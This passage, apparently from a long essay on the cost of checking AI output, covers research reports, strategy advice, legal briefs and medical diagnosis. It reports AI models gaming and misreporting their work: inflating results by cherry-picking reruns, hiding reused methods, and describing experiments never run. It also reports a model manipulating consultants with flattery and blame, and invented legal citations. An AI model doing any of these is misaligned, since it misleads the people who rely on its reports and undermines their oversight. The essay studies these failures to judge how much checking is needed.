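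One run shows how a synthesis can fail even when its numbers are right. Kosmos analysed the chemistry of mouse brains that had been cooled, a state that protects them from injury. Its results almost exactly matched those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos then looked for signs that the brain was making more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, from scratch. It found none and ruled out that explanation. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data can't settle this, because they record how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. Someone could rerun every line of the code and get identical numbers without noticing the problem, because noticing it takes knowledge of what this type of measurement can show.

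Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one run of Kosmos does 4.1 months of expert work, assuming that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each analysis. Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that its findings would have taken them 6.14 months on average.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how long the check would take. The percentages imply that 55 of the 102 statements came from data analysis and 28 from the literature. At two hours for each data analysis statement and fifteen minutes for each literature statement, re-deriving those 83 would take 117 hours, about a sixth of the 4.1 months. A checker saves a lot of time by knowing which results to look for, while Kosmos had to run many analyses that led nowhere.

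A sixth is probably too low, however. It assumes one paper per literature statement and leaves out the 19 synthesis statements, which failed most often. The 4.1 months also include time for every paper and analysis, many of which a good scientist would have skipped. A reader who wants to know whether Kosmos missed a better explanation in the same data would also have to check many of the discarded analyses.

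### Research write-ups that hide how the result came about

Readers of open-ended research often have to check how the author worked as well as what the author wrote. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. For comparison, Epoch AI used SDPO, a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

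Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported an improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method seemed to achieve 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training involves chance, so the same method gives a slightly different score each time, and reporting the best run makes a useless method look good. If scores typically vary by one point either way, the best of ten runs will be about one and a half points above the average. The reported score is real, so a reader can see the problem only by learning how many other runs there were. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned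 them in passing for some of its measures.

Epoch AI found this out by reading the models' work transcripts. In one, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The transcripts also showed that both methods drew on existing work that the write-ups barely acknowledged. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which was probably in its training data. It did not say so in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO".

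Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes delegating it less valuable. Their own check was easier than most because they had a human method to compare against, which an employer who asks for a new invention usually lacks.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make this sort of check practical to run on many papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set out the conditions a good one would have to meet. Nine AI agents then each wrote a paper on every follow-up and had to submit their code and experiment logs with it. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own logs.

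Someone with only the paper could not have seen either fault. An automated judge with the logs took about 28 minutes per paper, while an agent took more than 14 hours to write one. Those are machine times, so they don't show how long checking would take people compared with doing the work. They also leave out the scientists' effort in setting the conditions. Like the answer key in the exam example, each set of conditions was reused, in this case for nine papers.

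GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the agents being judged. Its own papers passed the integrity check 11 times out of 15, while those of the other eight agents passed 10 times in total. AI judges tend to favour their own output, and Queen and Zou found that this tendency has become stronger since researchers first described it, so the ranking of the agents is somewhat suspect. The standard was also strict, because a paper failed if it failed a single item.

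Logs can show that an experiment was run and what the results were, but somebody has to run it again to find out whether the results are repeatable. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports the cost of doing this in a project by SAI, an organisation co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago. SAI reviewed all 168 papers selected for talks at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, and completed full reproductions of 105. The median cost was about $8,900 a paper, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000. Only 8 of the 105 papers had more than 80 percent of their claims hold up.

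Broken code and missing files caused some of those failures, so not every failure means the original result was wrong. But reviewers had picked these papers from almost 24,000 submissions. Ordinary conference review evidently misses many defects, and AI-written research is being added to a literature that already contains them.

### Honest papers that fail for other reasons

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a kind of failure that no comparison with logs would catch. They worked with the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving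 one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented results. Subagents, which did parts of the job for the main agent, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents also gave up more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

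They lacked judgement about what would count as an answer. One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A reviewer can see from the paper alone that the inference is weak. But to say which better signals the agent should have tried, the reviewer has to know the problem well, and Nguyen's team had spent months on that problem.

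The human papers also helped show how much the agent's versions left out. One human paper cited 69 works and the agent's version cited 36. The other cited 52 and the agent's version cited 16. Reference counts are a crude measure, but without the human papers a reader would not have known how many to expect.

The writing slowed the check down further. Nguyen could not quickly tell what was important and what was noise, even after Kirgis and colleagues had asked the agents for a more readable version. David Africa, who graded the other paper, described it as "dense and heavily hedged". When a claim comes with forty lines of caveats, readers struggle to find fault with it or to use it.

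Grading each paper in depth took days, so the study covers only two. A conference reviewer typically has a few hours and no particular stake in the question, and NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line. NeurIPS twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected around half of the accepted papers. A conference's decision to accept or reject the agents' papers would therefore have been weaker evidence of their quality than the in-depth grading.

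The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Running one question again with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same faults. Newer models have not clearly closed the gap on related work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

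The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could also consult AI reviewers, which flagged many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Since both papers deserved rejection, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter AI reviewers can distinguish bad research from good or would have rejected good research too.

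## Strategy and other judgment calls

With enough time, a reader can check most of a research report by consulting the literature or rerunning its analysis. Neither method can settle a strategic recommendation, which is about what an organisation should do next.

Suppose the analyst's client reads the market brief and asks an AI system whether to enter the market. Entry costs $4 million. If demand is strong, the company will earn $10 million from it, and if demand is weak, nothing. The AI puts the chance of strong demand at 60 percent and recommends entry, because the expected profit is

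0.6 × $10 million − $4 million = $2 million

### Good decisions and good outcomes

The client may have to wait two years to learn how strong demand is, and even then the result is weak evidence about the advice. If 60 percent was the right estimate, entering was a good decision that still loses $4 million four times in ten. For a rival whose evidence supported only a 30 percent chance, entering would be a bad decision, with an expected loss of $1 million, but it would still gain $6 million three times in ten. The quality of a decision depends on what the decision maker knew or could have found out at the time, whereas the outcome also depends on luck.

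People have trouble judging a decision separately from its outcome. In experiments that the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, students rated the thinking behind other people's medical decisions and gambles as better when the results were good, even though the students knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known. A client who makes $6 million may likewise conclude that the adviser needs less checking next time.

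The client also never sees how the other option would have turned out. A company that stays out of the market, for example, doesn't learn what it would have earned there. Sometimes the advice changes the outcome. If an adviser warns of falling sales and the company responds by cutting prices, sales may hold up and make the warning look mistaken.

### How many decisions it takes to judge an adviser

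Luck averages out over many decisions, but slowly. Suppose an adviser answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60 percent of the time. A client wants to tell this adviser from a coin, using a two-sided test with a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when the adviser is no better than a coin, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the adviser's skill. The number of scored decisions needed is about

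n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The square roots measure how much luck affects a single decision, first for the coin and then for the adviser. At ten decisions a year, the client needs more than 19 years.

| Adviser is right | Scored decisions needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
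| 55% of the time | about 780 | 78 |
| 60% | 194 | 19 |
| 70% | 47 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 |

A single year's record is nearly useless for judging an adviser who is right 60 percent of the time. Flipping a coin would get six or more out of ten calls right 38 percent of the time, and the adviser would get five or fewer right 37 percent of the time.

Real track records are less informative than the formula suggests, because it assumes that every decision turns out clearly right or wrong and that the outcomes are independent. One recession can make five good decisions fail at once. The formula also assumes that the adviser stays the same, but AI companies replace their models within months. After 19 years, the client would have a record of a model that had been out of use for 18. Track records work better for organisations that make many similar decisions with quick results, such as a lender approving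 small loans.

### A contest with quick results

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) avoided most of these problems by studying 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Each project's total became public within weeks, even if an evaluator would have turned the project down. Language models read standardised summaries and predicted which project in every pair would raise more. The researchers gave the same task to 346 managers and asked three investors with MBAs to rank all 30 projects.

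The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with about 60 percent for the best investor. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the true ranking and 1 means a perfect match, the model scored 0.74, the investors between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers as a group 0.19. For at least one kind of business judgment, year-old AI models clearly outperformed the people who might have checked them.

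Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the best model's ranking with the best investor's, and the score fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which a person who adjusts a better forecaster's answers makes them worse. But the investor never saw the model's ranking or its reasons, so the result doesn't show whether someone who reads those reasons and spots a factual mistake could improve the forecast.

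Even this contest leaves a lot to luck. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69 percent of all the money. Csaszar and colleagues measured how much of the top five projects' money each evaluator would have captured by picking five projects. Twelve evaluators would have captured more than 83 percent, and all the others less than 50. The published totals imply that the twelve picked both the ring and the vacuum cleaner and that everyone else missed at least one. The managers were among the twelve, but the best investor was not, despite ranking the projects much better overall. An investor who cares about returns would therefore be judging evaluators largely on two projects.

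Most strategies are also harder to score quickly than a crowdfunding pitch. Kickstarter backers respond to a pitch within weeks, and no competitor changes its plans because of the evaluator's choice. A company that enters a market has to carry out the plan itself, over years, against rivals who react. Using AI may not improve managers' forecasts, either. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kanis and others in which a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision without necessarily making their predictions more accurate.

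### Checking the reasoning

A client who can't wait for the outcome can examine how the adviser reached the recommendation, starting with the assumptions. A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions matter by changing the inputs to see when the conclusion changes. In the market entry example, entry breaks even at a 40 percent chance of strong demand. The checker therefore only needs to confirm that the true chance is comfortably above 40 percent, not that it is exactly 60, which can save a lot of work.

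Changing one input at a time can also give the checker false comfort. If a competitor's price cuts would reduce the $10 million to $7 million, entry still makes $200,000. If the chance of strong demand is 55 percent instead of 60, entry makes $1.5 million. If both happen, entry loses $150,000. A spreadsheet can run every combination in seconds, but the checker has to know the industry to judge which combinations are likely.

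Reworking this spreadsheet won't show the checker an option that nobody put in it. The company might be able to license its product to a local firm and earn $3 million without investing anything. Entry would then be the wrong choice even though every number in the recommendation was correct. To find out whether a better option exists, the checker has to think of alternatives and estimate what each would earn, which is a large part of what the client wanted from the adviser.

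The most thorough check is for someone who hasn't seen the first analysis to redo it from scratch, which saves no time. Even then, the two analyses may agree only because they share a mistake. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed human-like biases in longer-term forecasts of computer-generated series of numbers, but not in short-term ones. Those models are old, but if newer ones have the same weakness, a manager and an AI could agree on a five-year forecast because they share the same bias.

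Suppose a strategist would spend ten days on the market entry question: six gathering facts and testing assumptions, three comparing options and one writing. A checker who properly repeats the first two jobs saves the day of writing, plus more time wherever the draft points to useful evidence, so the check-to-work ratio is below 0.9. A client could check much faster by reading the recommendation and asking whether it makes sense, but this only tests how convincing it is.

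### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had professionals make a strategic recommendation with and without AI. The 758 consultants who took part were about 7 percent of the firm's consultants below management level, and their results could affect their bonuses. Of these, 385 were assigned to develop a new shoe, a set of tasks that suited the AI. With GPT-4, they worked faster and graders rated their answers higher.

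The other 373 consultants got a problem that the designers had chosen because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. They had to advise the chief executive of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in to increase revenue. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Pasting everything into GPT-4 led to the wrong brand.

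One group worked without AI, a second had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 and training materials on how to use it. Separate graders, who did not know the right answer, scored how coherent and persuasive each memo was.

| Group | Right brand | Average time | Coherence, out of 10 | Time per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 | 44 minutes |
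| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 | 44 minutes |

The two groups of consultants with AI, combined, were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. They finished sooner, but dividing each group's average time by its share of right answers (last column) shows almost no gain. That measure also leaves out what a company would lose by investing in the wrong brand. The training seems to have made results worse, though the difference between the two AI groups is only borderline evidence of that.

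The coherence scores are the most worrying result for anyone who has to approve such memos. AI raised them even among consultants who chose the wrong brand. Adding the estimated effect of AI to the average score for wrong memos written without it gives about 7, while right memos written without AI averaged just under 6. The estimate for wrong memos is rough because it comes from only 105 people, but a manager who approved the most convincing memos could well have favoured the wrong ones.

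A manager could have caught the error by comparing the interviews with the spreadsheet, but that comparison was most of the task. The whole task, including the writing, took the unaided consultants 38 minutes.

The experiment can't show how often AI damages strategic work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one such problem, selected so that a model from spring 2023 would get it wrong. They note that a new model could become able to do such a task, and a current one might well notice the interview details. The experiment is still useful as a record of how skilled people behaved when a fluent assistant was wrong and they had everything they needed to find out.

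### Asking the AI to defend its answer

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's recommendation on a choice between clothing brands. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies. When a consultant first asked for a justification, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics in support of its original choice. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. In one reply it blamed the consultant, writing that "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

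These conversations appear to come from the BCG experiment. The task matches, and *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants, the same number who had GPT-4 for the brand problem. The 4,339 prompts probably cover all 244, at about 18 each, because 72 people would have had to send about 60 each in roughly half an hour. If the conversations do come from that experiment, the study examines the same people and the same old model more closely, and adds no separate evidence that AI misleads consultants.

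Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, criticised the study for using a dated model and doubted that the problem had a correct answer. The second objection seems weaker, because 84.5 percent of the consultants working without AI picked the brand that the designers considered right. Guessing would have produced about a third, so the documents evidently supported that choice. The company was fictional, however, so there is no fact about whether investing in that brand would have paid off.

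A more serious difficulty is that a good adviser would also defend a correct recommendation and offer more evidence for it. Questioning helps only if the adviser responds differently when the recommendation is wrong. If a model defends right and wrong recommendations equally hard, the checker learns nothing from its persistence. The checker also learns nothing by questioning a model that gives in whenever a user objects. In both cases the checker has to look at the evidence directly.

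The model's replies can also make checking harder. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the model gave consultants large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested, and every new figure is one more thing to check. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", but that goes beyond the evidence. The consultants were questioning the model in the chat window, and they could also have gone back to the interview notes, which the model's rhetoric could not change. Walsh reports that the researchers themselves recommend checking facts outside the chat.

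Much newer models are very persuasive when instructed to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, using models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In text conversations about British policy, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each.

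The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' suspicions that their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

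A typical conversation lasted around 14 minutes. The specialists who checked research reports in *DeepFact* needed about 25 minutes per claim, and at that rate 37 claims would take more than 15 hours. Many claims about public policy are easier to check, but an executive can't check them all during the conversation.

The participants were members of the public, and the models were instructed to persuade them, so the results don't show how a finance director would respond to an AI that simply recommends a plan. The effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, though such a slow decline offers little protection to a client who signs a contract the same afternoon.

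### When an experienced judge can tell quickly

Experienced people often judge a plan much faster than they could write one. A senior partner at a consulting firm may find the weakest point in a junior colleague's recommendation after reading it for five minutes. If such judgment is reliable, the check-to-work ratio for strategy could be very low, and most of the checks described above would be unnecessary.

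The psychologist Gary Klein found good evidence for fast judgment in his studies of fire commanders, who often recognised a workable plan almost at once without comparing alternatives. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the mistakes of confident experts. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that expert intuition should be trusted only if the situation contains regular patterns that a person could learn to recognise, and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback about which judgments were right. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

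Chess and much of firefighting meet both conditions. A shop manager who has drawn up hundreds of weekly staff rotas, and seen each succeed or fail within days, can probably spot a bad one at a glance. A chief executive who has overseen three acquisitions, each in a different economy and each taking five years to show its results, has had little chance to learn to recognize a good one. The arithmetic of the 194 decisions also applies to learning, because a person who can't tell skill from luck in an adviser's record will have the same trouble with their own.

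Frequent feedback does not guarantee good judgment either. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (*Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, 2025) collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms over five years and paid for accuracy. Firms see their sales constantly, yet their forecasts were poor. The errors were partly predictable, and the firms, especially the smaller ones, were too sure of their figures. Sales may depend too much on outside events for anyone to forecast them well, but a skilled judge would still know how uncertain the forecast was.

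Experts with reliable intuition face a further problem with AI drafts, because they learned that intuition from work by people. A partner may have found over the years that juniors who write clear, well-structured memos have usually thought the problem through. In the BCG experiment, GPT-4 made memos more coherent whether or not the recommendation was right, so clear writing was a weaker sign of careful thinking. The partner would need new experience, with feedback, to recognize careless work by an AI.

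A plan usually contains some judgments that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions and some that don't. An operations director who has watched a warehouse struggle through ten Christmas seasons may see within a minute that the warehouse can't handle the volume in the market entry plan. The director may have no better idea than anyone else whether customers will still want the product in five years.

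## Advice to people who cannot judge it

Someone who asks an AI system about chest pain, a lease or a gearbox noise often can't judge any of the answer, whereas an operations director can at least judge the part of a plan that concerns the warehouse. The person asking may still not know a year later whether the answer was right.

Economists call a service like this a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Buyers can see some qualities before they pay, such as the colour of a coat, and learn others through use, such as whether the coat keeps out rain. But they can't fully judge a credence good even after using it. In Darby and Karni's example, a patient whose appendix is removed will feel the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased. A driver whose car runs well after a $900 repair doesn't know whether a $50 part would have fixed it.

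Darby and Karni were mainly interested in fraud, because a mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair has a reason to exaggerate. A chatbot usually earns nothing from the treatment or lawsuit it recommends, so that motive is weaker. But the person asking is no better informed than the mechanic's customer, and a mistake is as hard to notice as fraud.

Economists test ways of protecting buyers in small experimental markets. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes one in which each consumer sees prices from four experts and either picks one or leaves the market. Participants play first without protection and then under two rules. Verifiability means experts can charge only for the service they provided, and liability means they can't leave the consumer's problem unsolved. In 2011, Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published a large experiment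 of this type, in which liability improved the market a great deal and verifiability had at best a minor effect.

A mechanic who hands over the old part shows that it was replaced, but not that it needed replacing. Similarly, the links under a chatbot's answer let a layperson confirm where a statement came from, but not whether it applies to their case. A client can sue a lawyer for negligent advice, but chatbot users mostly lack that protection because the companies behind general-purpose chatbots usually disclaim responsibility for their chatbots' advice.

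### The price of a second expert

The check-to-work ratio applies only to a checker who could do the task. A tenant with no legal training could not write a sound opinion on a lease however long they spent, so the ratio can't be calculated for them. The tenant can instead pay a lawyer, for whom the ratio does apply, to check the AI's opinion.

Suppose a lawyer would charge $800 to advise on the dispute from scratch, and checking the chatbot's answer takes half as long. The check costs $400, so the tenant saves half the fee.

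The tenant could also act on the answer unchecked. If the chatbot is wrong 10 percent of the time, the lawyer would catch 80 percent of its mistakes, and a mistake costs $3,000, then the check is worth

0.1 × 0.8 × $3,000 = $240

If the check is worth less than its $400 fee, the tenant can reasonably go without it. If a mistake could cost $30,000, the check is worth $2,400 and the tenant should pay for it. But the tenant doesn't know how often the chatbot is wrong, and may not know what is at stake. Someone who has never heard that withholding rent can lead to eviction will greatly underestimate the harm a mistake could do.

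Many people seem to use AI advice without checking it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines 153 descriptions on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some posted the advice for others to assess before acting on it. Most of the descriptions include no mention of a check. Some of those people may have checked without saying so, and people who post about their legal problems are not a random sample.

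Comparing answers from several models takes little time or money, but the models may share a mistake. Asking strangers brings in different knowledge, but a tenant who can't judge the chatbot's answer will also struggle to judge theirs. People who can't afford a lawyer would often get no advice otherwise, so an answer that is right nine times in ten may be a large improvement.

### Business advice in Kenya

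*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a field experiment on how AI advice affected 640 business owners in Kenya. Their businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to internet cafés. Half the owners got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, and half got standard training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers surveyed revenues and profits over about two and a half months.

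The assistant had no detectable effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been weak at the start did nearly 10 percent worse with it (an earlier version of the paper put the loss at about 8 percent), while strong performers may have gained over 15 percent. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 2.5 percent, which is probably too small for a study of this size to detect.

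The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger owners tended to pick suggestions that suited their circumstances.

A little knowledge can make an AI's advice quick to check. Suppose an AI suggests that a shop cut the price of an item from 100 shillings to 90. If the shop buys the item for 80, its profit on each sale falls from 20 shillings to 10, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. An owner who does this sum can reject the suggestion within a minute. Without it, the owner may see profits fall and still not know whether the price cut or a slow month caused the drop.

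Otis and colleagues randomised access to the assistant, but owners chose which suggestions to follow, so the difference between the groups is better established than the explanation for it. The study also used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. A current model might ask about profit margins before recommending a price cut, which would most help owners who had been choosing badly. Its advice would still depend on what owners told it, and some may not know their margins.

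David Holtz, one of the researchers, says there is some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap. Holtz says the assistant costs a few dollars per participant to run. An hour or two with a good coach could easily cost more than that, so the coach's time might account for most of the price of reliable advice.

### A lawyer's duty to check

When a lawyer uses AI, the client has someone to check the output who knows the field and can be held responsible. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out what American professional duties allow a lawyer to do when checking takes a lot of work. The lawyer can decline the task, do it without AI, or use AI only for parts that are easy to check. The lawyer can also check everything, even if that means redoing the work, or check what is practical and accept responsibility for the rest. The lawyer may not use the output without any review, though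 the American Bar Association's guidance lets lawyers check less once they have tested a tool on similar work.

Lawyers must not mislead a court, and they can't see how a model reached its answer or count on it to reflect reality. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) therefore expects every gain in efficiency from AI to bring a correspondingly greater need for manual checking, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a shorter article for the University of Auckland.

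*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, replies that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and each other's drafts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also objects that Yuvaraj gives no timings, which is fair, but it gives none for its own claim about editing.

Suppose a legal brief takes ten hours without AI: four to find cases, three to read them and three to write. A lawyer with an AI draft still has to read the cases, and might need another hour to compare the draft with them. That makes four hours, a ratio of 0.4 to the time without AI. The duty to read the cases doesn't cancel out the time saved, because the lawyer would have read them anyway.

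If the lawyer also repeats the search to check whether the AI missed a better case, the total is eight hours and the ratio is 0.8. A reader who replied to Slaw's critique wrote that the burden is as much about what AI omits as what it includes. Yuvaraj's claim looks plausible for work where omissions matter that much, but too pessimistic for other work.

### Cheap checks that people skip

Checking whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two in a legal database, but courts have found many filings in which nobody seems to have checked. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions in which a party relied on content that AI had invented. The list had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were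 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor that analysed the list.

The count tripled in less than ten months, but readers can't calculate an error rate from it because it doesn't include the total number of filings that used AI. Part of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder. The list also includes people who represent themselves, some of whom may not know how to look up a case.

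*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) claims that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the consequences of skipping the check are worse than the effort of doing it. That may be true of most lawyers, but judging by the list, plenty still skip the check despite the threat of sanctions. Slaw's critique blames lawyers who use general chatbots for legal research, and recommends specialist products. Those help, but they still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, which found that leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time, though those tools have probably improved since.

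The same article describes a change to Florida's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Software can do much of this checking. An AI agent in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found citation errors even in briefs lawyers filed before language models were available. The paper also warns that cheaper drafting will probably bring more filings. If the number of filings triples while the share with a false citation halves, courts will receive 50 percent more filings with false citations.

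Checking what a real case says takes longer than checking that it exists. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a court filing were made up. The lawyer submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The cases were real, so a search for invented citations would not have caught the problem. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, and the court imposed a $2,500 penalty.

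Checking whether a brief makes the best available argument is even harder. The lawyer has to look for cases the draft doesn't mention, anticipate the other side's reply and judge how a particular court will respond. Even the outcome doesn't show whether the argument was the best available, since a weak argument can win against a weaker one. Clients are poorly placed to do any of this. Lawfare lists as one reason legal services are expensive that they are credence goods, meaning buyers struggle to judge their quality even after buying them.

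### The Deloitte report

A large organisation can be in much the same position as the tenant. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte on the system for enforcing welfare rules. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, recounts how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a professor of constitutional law with a book outside her field. The book and several other references didn't exist, and a quotation from a federal court judgment was made up.

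Rudge spotted the false book at once because he knew the professor's work. The department could have found it without that knowledge by looking up the references, which would have taken a day or two at most. Instead, it published the report in July, and the errors became public in late August.

Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an AI model, and said the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. That claim is hard for a reader to assess, because a finding that stays the same after its sources are removed may have had other support or may never have depended on evidence. To find out, the department would have had to repeat the analysis or pay another firm to do it. Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, CFO Dive reports, or about 22 percent.

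### When the AI is more accurate than its checker

In medicine, as in law, AI advice usually reaches the person who needs it through a professional, whose time limits how much AI can save. In a study published in 2024, Ming Tai-Seale and colleagues studied physicians at UC San Diego Health who received AI drafts of replies to patients' messages. The physicians spent about 22 percent longer reading, and their replies were about 18 percent longer but took no less time to write. Most such replies are short, so reading a draft probably took about as much time as it saved. The drafts came from older models, but better drafts would still take time to read.

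These physicians presumably knew enough to correct a bad reply. On difficult cases, the AI may be better at diagnosis than the doctor who checks it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, which coordinates several AI agents working like a panel of doctors. The system had to question a simulated patient, order tests and decide when it had enough information to give a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who worked alone with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

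The comparison somewhat favours the AI. Сизов (2026) points out in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news article, that specialists or teams normally handle such hard cases, and the study didn't include them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that a hospital study is planned. But another 2026 study in *Science*, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), had a similar result. OpenAI's much older o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases.

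Suppose a generalist reviews the AI's diagnosis and has the final say. If the doctor always accepts it, accuracy stays at 83 percent and the review adds nothing. If the doctor always substitutes their own, accuracy drops to 36 percent. Between those extremes, let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its correct diagnoses that the doctor wrongly overrules, and b the share of its wrong ones that the doctor puts right. Then

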